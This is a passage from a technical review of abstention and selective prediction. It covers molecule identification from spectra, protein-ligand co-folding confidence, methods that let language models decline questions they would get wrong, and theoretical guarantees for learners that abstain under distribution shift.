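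If the system only has to include the right molecule in a list of 20, it can answer 15.5% of the spectra with a 6.7% error rate, or 42.5% with a 17.4% error rate. However, some of these successes require no skill. The benchmark's candidates for each spectrum always include the right molecule, so the list is certain to contain it when there are 20 candidates or fewer.

### Familiar molecules or short lists?

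The accepted molecules don't seem to be simply those most like the training data, since accepting the spectra with the smallest distances to the training data was barely better than choosing at random. But those distances depend on the network's own features, so the accepted molecules could still be closer to the training molecules in structure.

Short candidate lists better explain part of the success. Ranking spectra by the number of candidates alone achieved almost half of the possible improvement over random order (a normalized area of 0.55). When a spectrum has only one candidate, softmax gives that candidate a probability of 100% whatever the spectrum looks like, so the system accepts it first, and the benchmark guarantees that it is right.

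These easy cases can be common. In the contest data that Hoffmann and colleagues used, 38 searches of their database of biological molecules returned only one candidate. Outside a benchmark, a lone candidate may be wrong because the true molecule may be missing from the database. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover this situation. Since missing molecules accounted for most of COSMIC's confident errors, selective accuracy in real use could be noticeably lower than 94%.

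Short candidate lists are only part of the explanation. Jürgens and colleagues repeated the test with candidates chosen by mass instead of formula, which filled nearly every list to the limit of 256. The simpler networks were right on 14.1% of these spectra. The number of candidates became almost useless as a confidence score, with a normalized area of 0.97, but entropy still reached 0.48. The candidate probabilities must therefore contain information about which answers are right, although less than the main results suggest.

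They also removed the size limit on formula-based lists, some of which then held more than 20,000 candidates. The transformers' accuracy on the same spectra fell from 17.8% to 14.7%, while the normalized area for the highest candidate probability improved slightly, from 0.35 to 0.31. The longer lists therefore reduced the number of correct predictions without worsening the ranking of predictions by that probability.

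### When repeated predictions agree

Drug researchers often need to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits inside a protein. Co-folding models predict the three-dimensional structure of the two together from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. The ligand's predicted position and shape are called its pose.

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,600 structures released after the training cut-off for four leading models. They measured each structure's similarity to its closest training example by comparing the ligand's pose and the surrounding protein pocket. All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. However, most of the structures were fairly similar to training examples, with 75% of the ligands scoring above 50 on a similarity scale from 0 to 100.

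Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, used this benchmark to test whether repeated predictions agree more often when they are right. Seven models each produced 25 poses per complex. For every pose, Broster and colleagues measured the distance to the three most similar poses from the same model, counting anything over 2 ångströms as 2. Their agreement score is

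1 − (average distance)/2

An average distance of 0.2 ångströms, for example, gives a score of 0.9. If no pose has another within 2 ångströms, the score is zero.

They compared agreement against ipTM, the models' own estimate of how accurately they placed the ligand relative to the protein. A prediction counted as right if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its measured position, most of its contacts with the protein were correct, and the pose was physically possible.

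| Predictions considered | Accuracy when ranked by agreement | Accuracy when ranked by ipTM |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 61% |
| Highest-scoring half | 87% | 79% |
| Highest-scoring tenth | 96% | 92% |
| Lowest-scoring tenth | 6% | 27% |

Agreement performed better than ipTM, with an average AUROC of 0.87 against 0.76, and was particularly good at finding predictions to discard. Repeated predictions can still agree on a mistake. For one complex, 25 poses from the model Chai-1 had an agreement score of 0.89, but all of them narrowly missed the threshold for a correct answer. Such cases were evidently too rare to make the ranking unreliable.

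These results don't directly show whether models that are mostly wrong have reliable subsets, because 61% of the predictions were right overall. The complexes least similar to the training data are more relevant. Similarity to the training data separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77. As a rough estimate, if the similarity scores for right and wrong predictions followed bell curves of equal width, accuracy would be about 30% in the least similar quarter and 55% in the next, so most predictions would be wrong only in the least similar quarter.

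Agreement still ranked predictions well there. Broster and colleagues divided the complexes into four groups by similarity and found AUROCs of 0.85, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.86, from least to most similar. The least similar quarter contained 205 predictions that were also in the highest quarter for agreement, a coverage of about 7%. Of these, 169 (82%) were right. Only 31% of the 212 predictions with high similarity but low agreement were right.

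The accepted predictions are therefore not just the ones closest to the training data by this measure. But a complex that is unfamiliar by this measure can still be familiar in other ways. Škrinjar and colleagues found that most successes at low similarity involved ligands such as cofactors and relatives of amino acids or nucleotides, which appear in many different proteins in the training data. Many of the 205 predictions may involve such ligands. The predictions are also not independent, because they come from seven models applied to many of the same complexes.

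Distance from the training ligands alone is also a poor guide to which predictions are right. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports good predictions for ligands unlike those in the training data. Three co-folding models placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of the right location in at least 90% of 489 structures. This is easier than predicting the full pose, and all the ligands bound to the same enzyme. For short protein fragments, *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found that co-folding models did substantially worse on complexes not redundant with their training data.

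Škrinjar and colleagues found that ipTM distinguished right poses from wrong ones equally well regardless of their similarity to the training data. This is encouraging, but they tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong poses. When most poses are wrong, a score that ranks them equally well needs a stricter threshold to reach the same selective accuracy, which lowers coverage.

### Reliable subsets and useful ones

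Whether a small subset is useful depends on what happens to the inputs the system declines. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 spectra like those in the MassSpecGym test. At the strictest threshold that worked, the transformers would answer for about 180 of them and get about 170 right. Choosing 180 of the transformers' predictions at random would give about 31 correct answers.

A chemist looking for interesting molecules to study could find 170 good leads very useful, and the 9,820 declined spectra would create no extra work. A doctor who needs to identify a substance in a particular patient's blood would almost always get no answer. An environmental agency could not rule out a pollutant just because it was missing from the accepted answers.

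A search for leads may not need a reliable subset if the chemist can check each answer in the laboratory. The loosest threshold in the table would give about 1,825 answers, of which about 956 would be right. That is more than five times as many right answers as in the reliable subset, and finding each one would take just under two checks on average. But only about 30% of the last answers added are right, so finding each right one among them takes more than three checks.

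The best stopping point depends on the cost of a check. If a confirmed molecule is worth twice the cost of a check, the chemist should check any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, which is Chow's rule with α = 0.5. In the table, this means stopping at around 9% coverage, where three quarters of the accepted answers are right. A chemist with cheaper checks would accept more answers.

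Hoffmann and colleagues used COSMIC for this kind of search. Bile acids, which help the body absorb fat, are sometimes joined to amino acids. They generated 28,630 plausible structures of this type, searched for them in public data from mouse faeces and ranked the matches by confidence. They then examined the 12 highest-ranked structures that were missing from PubChem, a very large chemical database.

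Eleven of the 12 identifications appeared to be right. The researchers confirmed two by making the molecules and comparing their spectra, and nine by inspecting the fragments in the original spectra, which is weaker evidence because the prediction used the same data. With only 12 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy also runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. Even so, the search found amino acids that nobody had reported attached to bile acids before, and leaving most of the sample unidentified did not prevent this discovery.

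The researchers had also used a good chemical hypothesis to narrow the search before the model ranked anything. The result shows that abstention can help an expert who is able to narrow the search this way, but it is less informative about arbitrary unknown molecules.

A much broader search gave less clear results. Hoffmann and colleagues ran COSMIC on 17,414 public measurement runs, using a threshold that corresponded to an error rate of roughly 10%. COSMIC identified 3,530 structures, but about half of them (1,815) were already in its training data, leaving 1,715 that were new to the model.

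In a separate search of human samples, the researchers checked 30 confident identifications of acyl-carnitines, a family of molecules. Of these, 21 (70%) seemed to be right, compared with the 90% that the threshold might suggest. The researchers warn that the threshold does not guarantee that level of accuracy and that COSMIC's score is not a probability.

Small subsets can also be unrepresentative. In MassSpecGym, heavier molecules tend to have fewer candidates, which makes the system more confident. The accepted answers therefore probably include too many heavy molecules, and a chemist who used them to estimate the composition of a sample could be misled even if every answer were right.

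## Can language models decline the questions they would get wrong?

The chemists could count the bonds separating a test molecule from its nearest neighbour in the training data. Hardly anyone can do the equivalent for a large language model, because its training text is vast and usually unpublished. Even with access to the text, the comparison would be difficult. A model may not learn a fact that appeared only once, but it may be able to answer a new question using facts that appeared thousands of times. Researchers therefore use measurable stand-ins for distance.

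The obscurity of a question's subject is one proxy for the question's distance from the training data. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) compared questions about well-known and obscure subjects, divided into four groups by popularity. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, was wrong on 89% of questions in its worst group and 32% in its best. To reach 90% selective accuracy, meaning accuracy on the accepted answers, a filter based on a confidence score would have to accept right answers at about 4 times the rate of wrong ones in the best group and about 73 times in the worst.

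Invented subjects are always outside the training data. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six models made up an account of a non-existent concept 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Models that often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones, so general caution explains some of the better results.

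Models may find it easier to decline questions about invented subjects than about obscure real ones. *HalluHard* (2026) used the same question templates for fictitious artworks and papers and for obscure real ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the fictitious items. The suggested explanation is that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training text and a fictitious one leaves none. Those traces may be enough for a model to produce an answer but too few for it to answer correctly.

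Language is another stand-in for distance from the training distribution. *FactNet* (2026) divided 2,000 factual questions evenly among three tiers of languages. GPT-4o declined 2.1% of questions in the first tier and 3.5% in the third. This 1.4-point rise could offset only a very small drop in accuracy between the tiers.

Finally, researchers can ask models about specialist fields. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software, meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer.

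### Scoring an answer or training the model

The simplest way to make a language model abstain is to put a threshold on a score for its finished answer, without changing the model. The usual kinds of score apply, with some changes because an answer is a string of words rather than one of a fixed list of classes.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. The confidence score that takes the least compute is the average logarithm of those probabilities over the answer. An answer with two tokens at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores −0.51, the same as an answer with two tokens at 0.6 each. The score can be low because the probability is split among several ways to phrase the same fact, even if the model would give that fact every time.

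Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew ten extra answers to each question and grouped those that implied one another. The entropy of the groups' shares is 0 when all ten answers agree and 0.61 when they split seven to three. It is also 0 when the model repeats the same mistake in all ten.

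The model can also rate its own answer. It can state its confidence as a number, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such numbers are often too high. It can also be asked whether the answer is true, and the probabilities it gives to the words "True" and "False" are then compared to produce a score called P(True). A probe is a small error predictor, like those engineers add to classifiers, trained on answers marked right or wrong. Its input is the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it writes, rather than words or samples.

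The alternative to a threshold is to train the model to say that it does not know. R-Tuning uses examples to teach the model to add "I am unsure" on questions it originally got wrong. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training favours those with higher rewards. A right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention *r*, normally 0. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, which is 50% at *r* = 0, 75% at *r* = 0.5 and 25% at *r* = −0.5.

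In practice, choosing *r* gives the engineer little control over coverage, although this reasoning implies that it should. When Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with those three rewards, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In another test, models answered nearly everything at *r* = −1, where abstaining is penalized as much as a mistake. Coverage dropped abruptly at *r* = −0.9, although the models should have declined only questions they had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Raising *r* further had little consistent effect.

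Terven and colleagues describe one reason that rewards with a penalty for answering can be hard to learn from. Training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If every response attempts an answer, raising the penalty lowers all their rewards equally and leaves the comparison unchanged. The penalty therefore affects training only when some of the responses are abstentions.

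### Doubt without labels

R-Tuning and TruthRL both require labels that show which answers are right. Asaria and colleagues tested whether a model's own token probabilities could replace those labels. Using six open models with one to eight billion parameters, they scored each model's answers to a set of training questions by average token log-probability. They then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest-scoring answers and to repeat its own answer, right or wrong, to the rest.

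The 700 test questions, drawn from PopQA and TriviaQA, shared no subjects with the training questions. A different language model judged the answers. The original score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86. The table compares the label-free method with a version that abstained on answers known to be wrong.

| Model | Error rate before training | Error rate, label-free | Coverage, label-free | Error rate, with labels |
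|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 38.5% | 19% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 17.1% | 28% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 16.4% | 38% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 28.6% | 8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 18.5% | 9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 17.9% | 19% | 20.8% |

Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two methods on any model, but this does not show that the methods are equally good. The comparison also matched coverage only roughly. The versions trained with labels answered between about 15% and 50% of questions, so on two of the Qwen models the label-free version had an easier task because it answered fewer.

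Error rates fell sharply, but accuracy on the answered questions never reached 90%. Before abstaining, five of the six models were wrong on most questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 questions and got about 16 of those wrong. The models also withheld many right answers. For every 100 questions, Llama-3.1-8B withheld about 38 wrong answers and 24 right ones.

Confident mistakes are the main weakness. Asaria and colleagues report that on 36% of all questions, the model answered wrongly with confidence too high for the method to flag. They don't say which model or threshold this figure describes, but it must come from a much looser threshold than the results in the table, where wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions. A stricter threshold would have caught more of these mistakes but also rejected more right answers. The training can also reinforce confident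 mistakes, because a model learns to repeat any answer above the threshold.

The AUROCs may also overstate how well the score works on rare subjects, because they cover popular and rare subjects together, much as Heng and Soh's tests mixed photographs with sketches.

### Comparing methods at equal coverage

An abstention-trained model can have a low error rate because it declines the questions it would get wrong, because it declines a lot of questions overall, or because training improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes fewer mistakes, but the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

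They therefore measure the trained model's coverage, set a threshold on the original model to give the same coverage, and compare error rates. Suppose the original model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and each method declines 40. If the original model got 34 of the questions declined by the threshold wrong, 16 errors remain among 60 answers, an error rate of 27%. Suppose the trained model also declines 34 questions that the original got wrong, but among the 60 it answers, training has corrected five more answers than it has spoiled. It then makes 11 errors, an error rate of 18%. Its advantage comes entirely from better answers, since it is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

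In general, if the original model has an error rate *r*₀ and the system has coverage *c*, the error rate among its answers is

*r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − [(1 − *c*)/*c*]·*G*_dis

*G*_ans is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given, and *G*_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. In the example, *G*_dis is 85% for both methods, while *G*_ans is 0 for the threshold and 8.3% for the trained model.

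Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TruthRL had an average *G*_dis of 84.3%, compared with 59.5% for thresholding token probability and 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage was an average *G*_ans of 5.1%. It seems to have learned when to abstain about as well as a good score applied from outside the model, and also to answer better.

If so, training the original model only to answer correctly and then adding a confidence threshold should close the gap. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe as the confidence score. The table shows average error rates, with coverage matched to the abstention-trained method in each row. UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method, adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

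| Abstention-trained method | Its error rate | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, *r* = 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold applied to the original model. TruthRL did better than that threshold, but lost its lead when the thresholded model was also trained for accuracy. Across TruthRL's three reward settings, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where its error rate was about five percentage points lower. TruthRL was very slightly ahead on the other two models. With a threshold, the model's owner can also change coverage without retraining anything.

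Accuracy training sometimes made the token-probability, P(True) and semantic-entropy scores less reliable, particularly for Llama. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues trained a new probe on each model after accuracy training.

*G*_dis is easy to misread when most answers are wrong. If a model is wrong 95% of the time, declining at random already gives a *G*_dis of about 95%. At 5% coverage, the multiplier (1 − *c*)/*c* is 19, so raising *G*_dis from 95% to 100% lowers the error rate among answers from 95% to zero. Two methods with nearly the same *G*_dis could therefore have very different error rates on the questions they answer.

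PopQA comes closest to this situation. When the two original Qwen models answered only the questions they were most confident about, at the coverages set by UCPO (37% and 41%), more than half of their answers were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues matched coverage to TruthRL with *r* = 0, the lowest error rates of any method were 23% and 24% for the Qwen models, at about 20% coverage, and 28% for Llama, at 43% coverage. A stricter threshold might isolate a more reliable subset, but these results don't show one. The models had also trained on thousands of other PopQA questions, so they were familiar with this kind of question.

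### Do learned signals transfer?

A probe learns what a model's hidden states look like before a mistake. If these states look much the same across subjects, a probe trained on one subject should work on another.

The most encouraging evidence comes from mathematics. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, at every token of a worked solution, the probability that the final answer would be right. The system abandons an attempt as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold. Without abstaining, Phi-3, a small open model, solved 16% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench. When the system abandoned 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best rival method, and it kept about two fifths of the right answers.

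A probe trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Phi-3 solves 87% of the grade-school problems, so the probe was trained mostly on correct attempts, yet it could still rank the model's attempts on OlympiadBench, where most were wrong. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K was slightly weaker but still beat every rival method. However, both datasets contain mathematical problems with worked solutions, so the signs of a mistaken calculation may be similar at both levels.

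Factual questions have proved harder. Terven and colleagues trained a selector, an extra component that judges the model's answers, on Qwen3-14B's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector released answers to more questions than a calibrated P(True) score did (30.9% against 20.2%), with a lower error rate (14.5% against 23.0%). On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector still ranked answers better than P(True) without retraining (AUROC 0.79 against 0.65), but it released answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong.

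The average score was negative, which is worse than abstaining on every question, since an abstention scores zero. The average is positive only if accuracy on the answered questions exceeds the confidence the user requested, which was 65% or 85% in these tests. The automatic marking somewhat overstated the error rate because it required a match with a listed answer. A partial human review found 19 NQ-Open responses wrongly marked as errors. With those corrected, the average score was still slightly negative, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small benefit.

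Other methods have done worse at the ranking itself. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors that use the activity of neurons associated with false statements. Their AUROC averaged 0.78 within a field and 0.56 across fields, where chance is 0.5. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two of three question sets, but they did not transfer reliably to the third, possibly because the sets differed in answer format and kinds of error.

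*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports success with probes that look for statements a source text does not support. They scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on a question-answering dataset they had not trained on. This task may transfer more easily than judging facts from memory, because the evidence is in the input. Even so, the default threshold was further off on the new dataset.

Trained abstention can also transfer, at least for questions that have no answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026, *Abstain-R1*) trained a three-billion-parameter model to recognise questions with missing information or false premises and explain what was wrong with them. On their own test, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training. The rate also rose on two benchmarks the model was not trained on. On Abstain-QA, it rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while the share of answerable questions the model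 wrongly declined rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, it rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but that test counted only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Recognising that a question is unanswerable is a different skill from recognising one's own ignorance, which the reward discouraged. For an answerable question, the model received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know", so guessing always scored better than admitting ignorance. The penalty did reduce the share of answerable questions that the model declined in the main test, from 36.2% to 20.4%. But it also means that the gains on unanswerable questions are little evidence that a model would decline questions about facts it never learned.

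### Current models on specialist questions

These experiments on thresholds and training used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The strongest current models no longer get most questions like those in AA-Omniscience wrong. In that test, models are told to answer only if they are confident, and their score is the percentage of questions they get right minus the percentage they get wrong. A model that never answered would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original 2025 test.

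Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is an updated version of the benchmark without the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score, 54. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. About 93% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right.

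Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions. It gave more right answers than Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. If partly right answers count as abstentions, Carbon has the lower loss under Chow's rule unless the penalty for an abstention is more than about 65% of the penalty for an error. Its lower loss does not show that Carbon is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because Fable answered far more questions and might have matched Carbon's accuracy at the same coverage.

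The hallucination rate on its own is even less informative, because a model can reach a low rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer very few. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

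## What can be proved when test inputs may come from anywhere?

No learner can guarantee accuracy on arbitrary target data if it must answer every input. A learner that can abstain can guarantee few errors under certain assumptions about the true labels, but it can't guarantee that it will answer many of the inputs.

When there are two possible labels, two labelling functions can agree on every input the source can produce and disagree on all others. The training data are the same whichever function is true, so the learner produces the same predictor. If the source can't produce any of the target inputs, every answer is right under one function and wrong under the other. The two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Unlabelled target inputs don't help, because they are also the same under both functions.

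Worst-case accuracy falls as the number of classes grows. With 182 species, there could be 182 functions, no two of which give any unseen photograph the same label. The predictor's accuracies under these functions add up to 100%, so under at least one of them it is right on no more than 0.55% of the photographs.

A classifier can fail on the target even if every target input could also have come from the source. For example, a classifier that is right on 99% of source inputs gets everything wrong if the target consists only of the other 1%. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary needs to find only one input that the classifier gets wrong and repeat it.

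One way to get a guarantee is to restrict the shift. For example, if no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, the error rate can at most double. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions of this kind are needed. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions, including that some rule in a small known class fits the target perfectly. The other way is to let the learner abstain.

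### Answering only where all consistent rules agree

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules. Its strategy keeps every rule in the class that fits all the training labels. It answers an input if all these rules agree on its label, and abstains otherwise.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each rule in the class gives the label 0 below some threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. The training inputs run from 0 to 10, with none between 3 and 5. Those up to 3 are labelled 0, and those from 5 are labelled 1. Any threshold above 3 and up to 5 fits these data. At 4, a threshold of 3.5 gives the label 1 and a threshold of 4.5 gives 0, so the system abstains. It abstains everywhere between 3 and 5 and answers everywhere else. At 100, for example, it gives the label 1, because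 every threshold that fits the data gives that label.

If the true rule is in the class, this system never gives a wrong answer. The true rule fits the training data, so it is one of the rules that must agree before the system answers. This argument holds wherever the test input comes from.

No strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs than one that answers only when all rules consistent with the training data agree. If a system answers an input on which two of these rules disagree, the rule that contradicts its answer could be the true one.

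The system's coverage, unlike its accuracy, depends on where the inputs come from. For a finite class of *M* rules and *m* training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage on new source inputs is at least

1 − (*M* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*m*

With 100 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 99.3%. No corresponding bound exists for the target data, which could all lie between 3 and 5.

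For infinite classes of rules, coverage can be zero even on source data. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, the rules are straight lines in a plane and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. For any new point on an arc, some line cuts off that point and its immediate surroundings while classifying every training example correctly. The consistent rules therefore give conflicting labels to every new point, however many examples the learner has.

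### When the true rule is outside the class

Now suppose that the true label changes back to 0 at 50. The training inputs stop at 10, so the data and the consistent thresholds are the same as before. All the thresholds still give the label 1 at 100, which is now wrong. More training data between 0 and 10 would narrow the gap between 3 and 5 but wouldn't correct the answer at 100.

The proof fails because no single threshold describes the true labels. Allowing rules that change label a second time would fix this, but the rules that fit the training data would then disagree about every input above 10, so the system would abstain on all of them. If the class contained every possible function, the system would abstain on everything except the training inputs. The rules agree beyond the training data only because the class is restricted, so their agreement is only as trustworthy as those restrictions.

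El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect. Under certain conditions, their system can match the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers. Their result doesn't solve the problem at 100, where every threshold that fits the training data is wrong.

### Using target inputs without their labels

A learner that tolerates a few errors can sometimes answer far more inputs if it has access to the target inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with rules that assign the label 1 inside one interval and 0 elsewhere. If every training label is 0, any new input might still lie inside a tiny interval labelled 1, so the agreement strategy abstains on every new input.

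But the true interval contains no training inputs, so it must fit inside one of the gaps between them. The learner can count the unlabelled target inputs in each gap, reject any gap that holds more than ten, and answer 0 everywhere else. It will then make at most ten mistakes on those target inputs.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to other classes of rules with two labels. It takes *n* labelled source examples, *n* unlabelled target inputs and an error tolerance ε, and proceeds as follows:

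1. Train a rule *h* that fits all the source labels.
2. Find another rule in the class that agrees with *h* on every source example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining target inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on at most a fraction ε of all the target inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and return to step 2.

Step 2 needs only an ordinary training procedure. The engineer gives each remaining target input the opposite of *h*'s label, adds *n* + 1 copies of each source example with its usual label, and trains on the result. Because of the copies, a mistake on one source example counts more than mistakes on all the target inputs combined, so the new rule contradicts *h* only on target inputs.

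In the threshold example, suppose *h* has its threshold at 4. Of 1,000 target inputs, 120 lie between 3 and 4 and five lie between 4 and 5. With ε = 1%, Rejectron first finds a threshold just above 3, which disagrees with *h* on the 120 inputs, and rejects that region. The remaining alternatives disagree with *h* on at most five inputs, or 0.5%, so the algorithm stops. It answers those five inputs and may get them wrong, whereas the agreement strategy would have abstained on them.

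When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that *h* gets wrong make up at most a fraction ε of all target inputs. If they made up more, the true rule would disagree with *h* on all of them while agreeing with it on the source examples, so the algorithm would have found an alternative with enough disagreement to continue. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

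### What the joint bound covers

The main theorem bounds two quantities together. The first is the share of all target inputs that the system answers wrongly. The second is the share of source inputs that it rejects. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first is at most 2ε\* and the second at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 3 for straight lines in a plane. The table gives the bounds for δ = 0.05.

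| Source examples | VC dimension | Target inputs answered wrongly, at most | Source inputs rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 18.7% | 9.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 21.6% | 10.8% |

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can make the sum of the two quantities shrink faster than √(*d*/*n*). For those classes, halving the sum takes about four times as much data. In ordinary learning without a shift, error shrinks roughly as *d*/*n*, so halving it takes about twice as much.

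It may seem odd to limit rejections on the source when the system will be used on the target. But no useful limit on target rejections can hold for every target, since the right response to some targets is to reject everything. The source limit rules out a system that rejects everything everywhere. It also limits target rejections indirectly:

target rejections ≤ source rejections + TV

TV is the total variation distance between the source and target distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. If the system rejects 1% of source inputs and TV is 0.3, it rejects at most 31% of target inputs. If TV is 1, the limit is at least 100%, which every system satisfies.

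Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea on handwritten letters. They trained one classifier to recognise eight lower-case letters and another to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, so that the system could reject inputs that looked like target data. Half the target inputs were upper-case letters in one test and nearly identical copies of a few letters that the first classifier got wrong in the other. In both tests, the system achieved low error rates and rejected few source inputs.

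SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without seeing target data, also did well with the upper-case letters. It rejected 46% of that mixture, with an error rate of 0.8%. It failed on the repeated mistakes because it couldn't learn from the source data that they would be common. Unlabelled target data were therefore essential against the adversary but not for the more natural shift. In both tests, the simple system worked mainly by rejecting the unfamiliar half of the target, so its success doesn't show that it could find right answers among unfamiliar inputs.

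### A price on abstention

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) uses Chow's loss, which adds a penalty α for each abstention, instead of separate limits on errors and rejections. Its algorithm chooses abstentions to minimize the worst-case loss, given that the true rule could be any rule that fits the source labels.

In the threshold example with α = 0.2, answering all 1,000 target inputs could lead to 120 errors, for a loss of 120. Rejecting only the 120 inputs between 3 and 4 adds 24 to the loss and leaves up to five errors, for a total loss of up to 29. Rejecting all 125 uncertain inputs gives a loss of 25 and leaves no possible errors, so the algorithm rejects them all.

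If the true rule is in the class, the expected loss per target input is at most

α·TV + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*

The second term is the usual loss from learning with limited data. For the three rows of the earlier table, it is 0.3%, 0.004% and 0.43%. The first term is the loss from abstaining on inputs to which the target distribution gives more probability than the source distribution does. Kalai and Kanade's proof compares the algorithm with an imaginary learner that can identify the target inputs the shift has altered and abstains on exactly those. The algorithm could have abstained on the same inputs, so its worst-case loss can be no higher than that learner's.

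The bound is therefore almost as tight as it could be if both distributions were known. It also avoids the slower √(*d*/*n*) rate, because it doesn't limit source rejections separately. But when the source and target have no inputs in common, TV is 1 and the bound is slightly above α. Never answering has a loss of exactly α, so the theorem doesn't show that the algorithm does better than that.

Total variation distance can also make a harmless shift look expensive. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and target inputs between 0 and 0.5. TV is 0.5, although the source covers the whole target. Kalai and Kanade therefore prove a tighter bound for any *k* of at least 1:

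α·*D*_k + 2*dk* log₂(3*n*)/*n*

*D*_k measures only the part of the target distribution that exceeds *k* times the source distribution. Here, no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, so *D*₂ is zero. With α = 0.2, *d* = 1 and *n* = 10,000, the bound falls from 0.103 to 0.006.

### Faster algorithms and their assumptions

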